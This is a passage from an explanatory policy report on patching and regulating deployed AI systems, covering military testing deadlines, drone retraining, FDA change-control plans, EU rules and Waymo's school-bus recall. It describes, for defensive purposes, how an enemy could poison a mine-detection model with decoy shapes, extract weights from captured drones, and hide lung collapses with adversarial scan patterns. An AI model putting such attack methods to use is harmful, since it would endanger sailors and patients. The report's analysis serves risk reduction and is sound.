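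For a later review, GAO looked at 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects and surveyed an official from each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials can't represent the whole department. But a short test before release is much riskier if nobody monitors the system afterwards, because the remaining faults appear in live use.

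The formula for the best testing time helps show how fast testers would have to work to meet the 30-day target. Suppose a bad model in an important military role could do $5 billion of damage, the chance that it is bad is 10%, and each hour of waiting costs $2,000. If testers reduce the remaining risk by about 2% an hour, they should test for about 18 days. If they work at half that speed, they should test for 33 days, which misses the target. These numbers are invented, and cutting a test office in half would not necessarily halve its speed. Still, a department that wants to field models sooner has a strong reason to employ more testers, and Hegseth's policy sets the deadline without providing the capacity to meet it safely.

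A single deadline for every use also makes little sense. A model that summarises meeting notes can go to users after a few days of checks, with people reading its output. A model that ranks targets needs much longer, and an outdated one may be safer than a new one whose errors are still unknown. The 30 days also start when a company launches a product, regardless of whether attackers are exploiting the old model. If they are, 30 days may be far too long.

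A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, complicates urgent fixes. It requires contract terms to ensure that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system that the national security agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a ban on changing military models without prior approval. The rule protects soldiers from a supplier withdrawing a model in the middle of an operation, and from unannounced changes like Grok's. But a supplier that discovers a serious jailbreak may also have to wait for permission before repairing the military's copy. The department could avoid most of that delay by agreeing in advance which filter updates count as routine.

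### What still goes wrong near the front

Retraining in the field usually starts with very few examples. A crew that meets a new type of mine might have 20 usable recordings of it. If developers train on 15 and test on the other five, a model that misses one mine in five will still find all five in about a third of such tests. Several recordings of the same mine don't help much, because they show it in the same position on the same patch of sea floor. Developers can paste images of the new mine onto other backgrounds, but a model trained on these may learn to recognize traces of the pasting. Until the crew has more real examples, sailors should keep reviewing the images themselves as a fallback.

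An enemy can also poison a model without access to the Navy's computers, by choosing the examples it is retrained on. He might scatter harmless objects shaped like a new mine, so that the drones report hundreds of false alarms. The crew inspects a few, labels the shape as harmless and retrains the model to ignore it. The enemy then lays real mines in the same casing. Even if divers inspect ten randomly chosen objects and find no mines, up to about a quarter of the rest could still be mines at the usual 95% confidence. A crew should therefore be much slower to teach a model to ignore a shape than to teach it to report one, even though this means more false alarms.

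Local updates make the units' models drift apart. If six units each retrain every two weeks, there will be 156 versions after a year. If one unit then finds that a certain coating hides mines from its model, nobody will know which other units have the same weakness, and the repaired model may do badly on their sea floors. Engineers can't merge two sets of weights as reliably as they merge two edited documents. It is safer for the units to share their labelled recordings with a central team, which regularly trains a common model on them, and to make only small adjustments locally. Every drone's version number, training data and test results should be on record, so that a staged release can start with the units where a fault would do least harm. Jamming will sometimes block these exchanges, and a unit that has been out of contact for a month may have to choose between its own well-adapted model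 and a common one that includes a security fix.

The enemy recovers some lost drones. Encryption protects the model on a drone that is switched off, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, so a skilled opponent who captures one intact may be able to extract the weights. The opponent can then secretly test decoys and disguises against the model as often as he likes. The crew should treat the loss of a drone as the possible start of an exposure window, even before it sees an attack. Fast updates help because a captured model becomes less useful to the enemy as newer models replace it, though a version retrained from the same starting point will probably share many of its weaknesses. A drone should also carry only what its mission needs. It should hold the public key that checks updates but never the private key that signs them, because anyone who extracted the private key could send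 false updates to the rest of the fleet.

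## Legal limits on changing a system in use

The Pentagon can waive many of its own rules to get an update out faster, but a company that sells AI for reading medical scans can't waive the rules of its regulator. The regulator approved one version of the product based on tests of that version. If the company retrains the model to close a security hole, those tests no longer cover the product, and the company may need new approval. In that case, hospitals can lawfully keep using the vulnerable version but can't get the repaired one until the regulator approves it.

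No regulator has to approve changes to the email assistant, so its provider can release a new filter immediately. A government can still intervene after a release, as the export-control order on Fable 5 showed.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most new medical devices may go on sale. Under rules cited by the law firm Knobbe Martens, any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission. But makers of connected devices are also legally required to provide patches, either regularly or as soon as possible depending on the type of vulnerability, and a patch may itself need a new submission (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

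FDA guidance from 2017 eases this conflict for ordinary software. A change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device usually needs no new submission. This would cover a patch to the device's login page but seldom a retrained model, because retraining can change any of the model's answers.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some retraining before anyone does it. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the two together, and that the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a further submission for each one. A plan has three parts:

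- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker expects to make and how well the device must perform afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance divides this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

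The maker must follow the plan exactly, and any departure from it or change outside it requires a new submission, according to Mondaq. FDA Law Blog (2025) notes that the agency wants a plan to contain only a "limited number" of specifically described modifications. A plan to make "any change needed for security" would therefore probably be rejected.

A repair that amounts to a recall may not qualify either. The FDA Group, a consultancy, seems to consider plans unsuitable for changes that address safety issues or recalls, so a maker should ask the FDA before relying on its plan for such a repair. The FDA has also become more interested in where training data comes from. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in the FDA's questions about data control and poisoning, which matter for any plan that allows retraining.

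### Retraining a scan reader under a plan

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A researcher shows that adding a faint pattern, invisible to doctors, makes the program miss most collapsed lungs, so someone who broke into a hospital's image store could hide an urgent case. The company had foreseen tampering, so its plan allows it to retrain the same model on new scans, including tampered ones, as long as the program's purpose, patient group and type of scan stay the same. The plan also specifies the tests that a retrained model must pass.

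| Test | Limit in the plan | First attempt | Second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lungs found, all scanners | At least 376 of 400 | 380 | 379 |
| False alarms on healthy scans | At most 80 of 1,600 | 72 | 75 |
| Collapsed lungs found, portable scanners | At least 45 of 50 | 43 | 46 |
| Collapsed lungs found in tampered scans | At least 90 of 100 | 93 | 92 |

The first attempt fixes the weakness and passes the overall tests, but it misses too many collapsed lungs in scans from portable machines. The company can't release this version, and it can't lower the limit without going back to the FDA. The company adds more portable scans to the training data, and the second attempt passes every test. The plan then requires two weeks of shadow deployment at three hospitals before a staged release.

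If retraining and testing take three weeks, the fix is ready for release after 35 days. Without a plan, the company might spend another 30 days preparing a submission and 90 days waiting for a decision, for a total of 155 days. The 90 days is the FDA's target for the most common type of application, and it excludes time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If attackers used the weakness to harm one patient a week, they would harm 5 patients with the plan and about 22 without it.

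But a company that keeps retraining and retesting may eventually pass the tests in this plan by luck. A model that finds only 86% of collapsed lungs on portable scans still has a 28% chance of finding at least 45 in a random set of 50. A good plan limits the number of attempts or uses many more portable scans.

The plan also covers only the repair that the company expected to make, which was retraining. If its engineers find that a separate filter to reject tampered scans before they reach the model would work better, the company may need to make a new submission before releasing it, even though it could release a retrained model at once. Until a fix is ready, hospitals can have a doctor read every scan without the program's help, but urgent cases may then wait longer.

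### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider needs a new assessment after any substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

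A provider can therefore plan a repair in advance, much as a device maker can in the United States. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 expressly exempts changes that the provider set out in the original technical documents. A model retrained once to stop an attack doesn't continue to learn in this sense, so its provider must rely on the general definition.

The definition is harder to apply to unplanned repairs. A fix that restores a system's compliance could count as "affecting" that compliance, just as a fix that breaks it would. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, is clearer because its recitals generally exempt security updates that reduce risk and leave a product's purpose unchanged. The uncertainty matters less where providers assess their own systems, as they may for most of the uses listed in the AI Act, because they have to repeat the assessment but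 don't have to wait for an outside body.

Articles 72 and 73 require the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after sale, and to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. While investigating an incident, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This need not delay an urgent repair for long, because the provider doesn't need their permission. The provider should also keep a copy of the faulty version.

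The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the act, postponed the high-risk duties when it came into force in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The rules on modification and incidents in high-risk systems will probably have little effect before those dates. Systems already on sale by the relevant date will generally be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to keep patching an old design when they ought to replace it.

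An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the act doesn't require them to get approval before changing a model.

### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The table combines the deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page with those in the AI Act.

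| Event | Law | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Cyber Resilience Act | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, full notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
| Severe security incident | Cyber Resilience Act | The same first two steps, then a final report within a month |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | AI Act | 15 days |
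| Death linked to a high-risk AI system | AI Act | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | AI Act | 2 days |

Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready* that the Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software. It applies to a company that sells an AI gateway or filter for customers to install. If people use the email assistant only through a browser, it is probably an online service outside the act. If the provider also offers an app for people to install, the act covers the app and any of the provider's own servers that the app needs to work. Medical devices and cars have their own rules and are mostly exempt. So is free software that nobody supplies commercially, which should put many open-weight models outside the act.

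According to Jones Day (2026), the reporting duty applies to products that were already on the market and continues after the maker stops supporting them. Addleshaw Goddard adds that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, as can the company's own monitoring.

These deadlines put only indirect pressure on companies to repair a vulnerability quickly. The 14 days start when a fix exists, so a company that takes six months to write one hasn't missed that deadline. TechTarget notes that a company also doesn't have to report a vulnerability that it patches before anyone exploits it. Microsoft spent months repairing EchoLeak but had no evidence of a real attack, so the reporting duty would not have applied. From 11 December 2027, makers must also remedy vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, release security fixes separately from new features.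 Separate releases should make rollbacks safer too.

cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that companies will often have to report a flaw before a patch exists, so the EU's reporting platform will be a list of unfixed weaknesses and a very attractive target for attackers. Authorities may delay passing on a report in some circumstances, which lowers the risk of a leak but also keeps the warning from people who could protect themselves.

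### Waymo's school-bus recall

US law treats vehicles differently from medical devices. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they can usually update software without prior approval. If they find a safety defect, they must file a recall, even if they have already repaired it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed such a recall in December 2025 after its cars, which had not been attacked, drove past stopped school buses.

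Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an ordinary update. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children were still getting on or off.

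| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo has deployed the August release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
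| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The rollout ended 56 days after the first known case. Waymo took 38 days to identify the fault and decide to release a fix, 6 to get the fix to the first cars and 12 more to reach the rest. The legal process did not delay the fix, because the recall came 23 days after the last car was updated. The recall gave NHTSA a stated remedy and a completion date against which to judge later incidents.

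Austin's school district told Waymo on 20 November that there had been five violations since 5 November, when the company said it had resolved the problem. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. But two or three more violations followed a four-hour test in early December, in which Waymo ran two cars around seven of the district's buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all.

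At least one of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The update could not have prevented this, because the worker, who was acting as the fallback, made the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

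*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents involved a collision. The first claim may be true. Austin's bus cameras record over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but nobody can compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers without knowing how often its cars meet a stopped bus.

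NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. It says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025 but keeps the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that the new query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is not a finding that the fix failed. The query could lead to a demand for another recall. Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not published a verdict on those later changes.

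### Do approval rules slow repairs or prevent bad ones?

The argument that approval slows urgent repairs rests mostly on how long the procedures take. Nobody seems to have counted the attacks that succeeded while a finished fix waited for a regulator. If Waymo had needed a 90-day review after deciding on its fix on 30 October, for example, no car would have received the update until late January, and its cars would have kept passing school buses until then unless Waymo took them off the road. A military supplier that needs permission to fix a jailbreak could face a similar delay.

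The school-bus fault, however, came from an update that no regulator had to approve. Older evidence from medical devices suggests that software faults often come from updates. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them (79%), a change made after the software's first release introduced the defect. These figures leave out changes that went well, so they don't show how likely any one change is to fail. They are still a good reason to check a repair as carefully as the original product.

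Approval prevents a bad fix only if someone tests the situation where the fix fails. Waymo's engineers had real buses to test with in December and still didn't prevent the violations that followed. A regulator reading their results probably wouldn't have done better. A predetermined plan is more promising because the maker has to commit to its tests before it has a fix to defend. In the scan reader's case, that commitment stops the maker from releasing a model that looks good on average but fails on portable scanners.

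Regulators should also make it easy to restrict a system while its maker works on the fix. A restriction can inconvenience people, but it is much less likely than a retrained model to create a new, unknown fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes an example. In April 2026 the company limited freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, then lifted the limits once it had put other safeguards in place. In May seven more cars entered construction zones. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes, and began to resume it 37 days later with new software. To deal with flooded roads, Waymo also limited where its cars could go in bad weather while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

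Waymo could have done the same around Austin's schools. The school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road for a little over eight hours each school day until it had a better fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its recent updates were sufficient.
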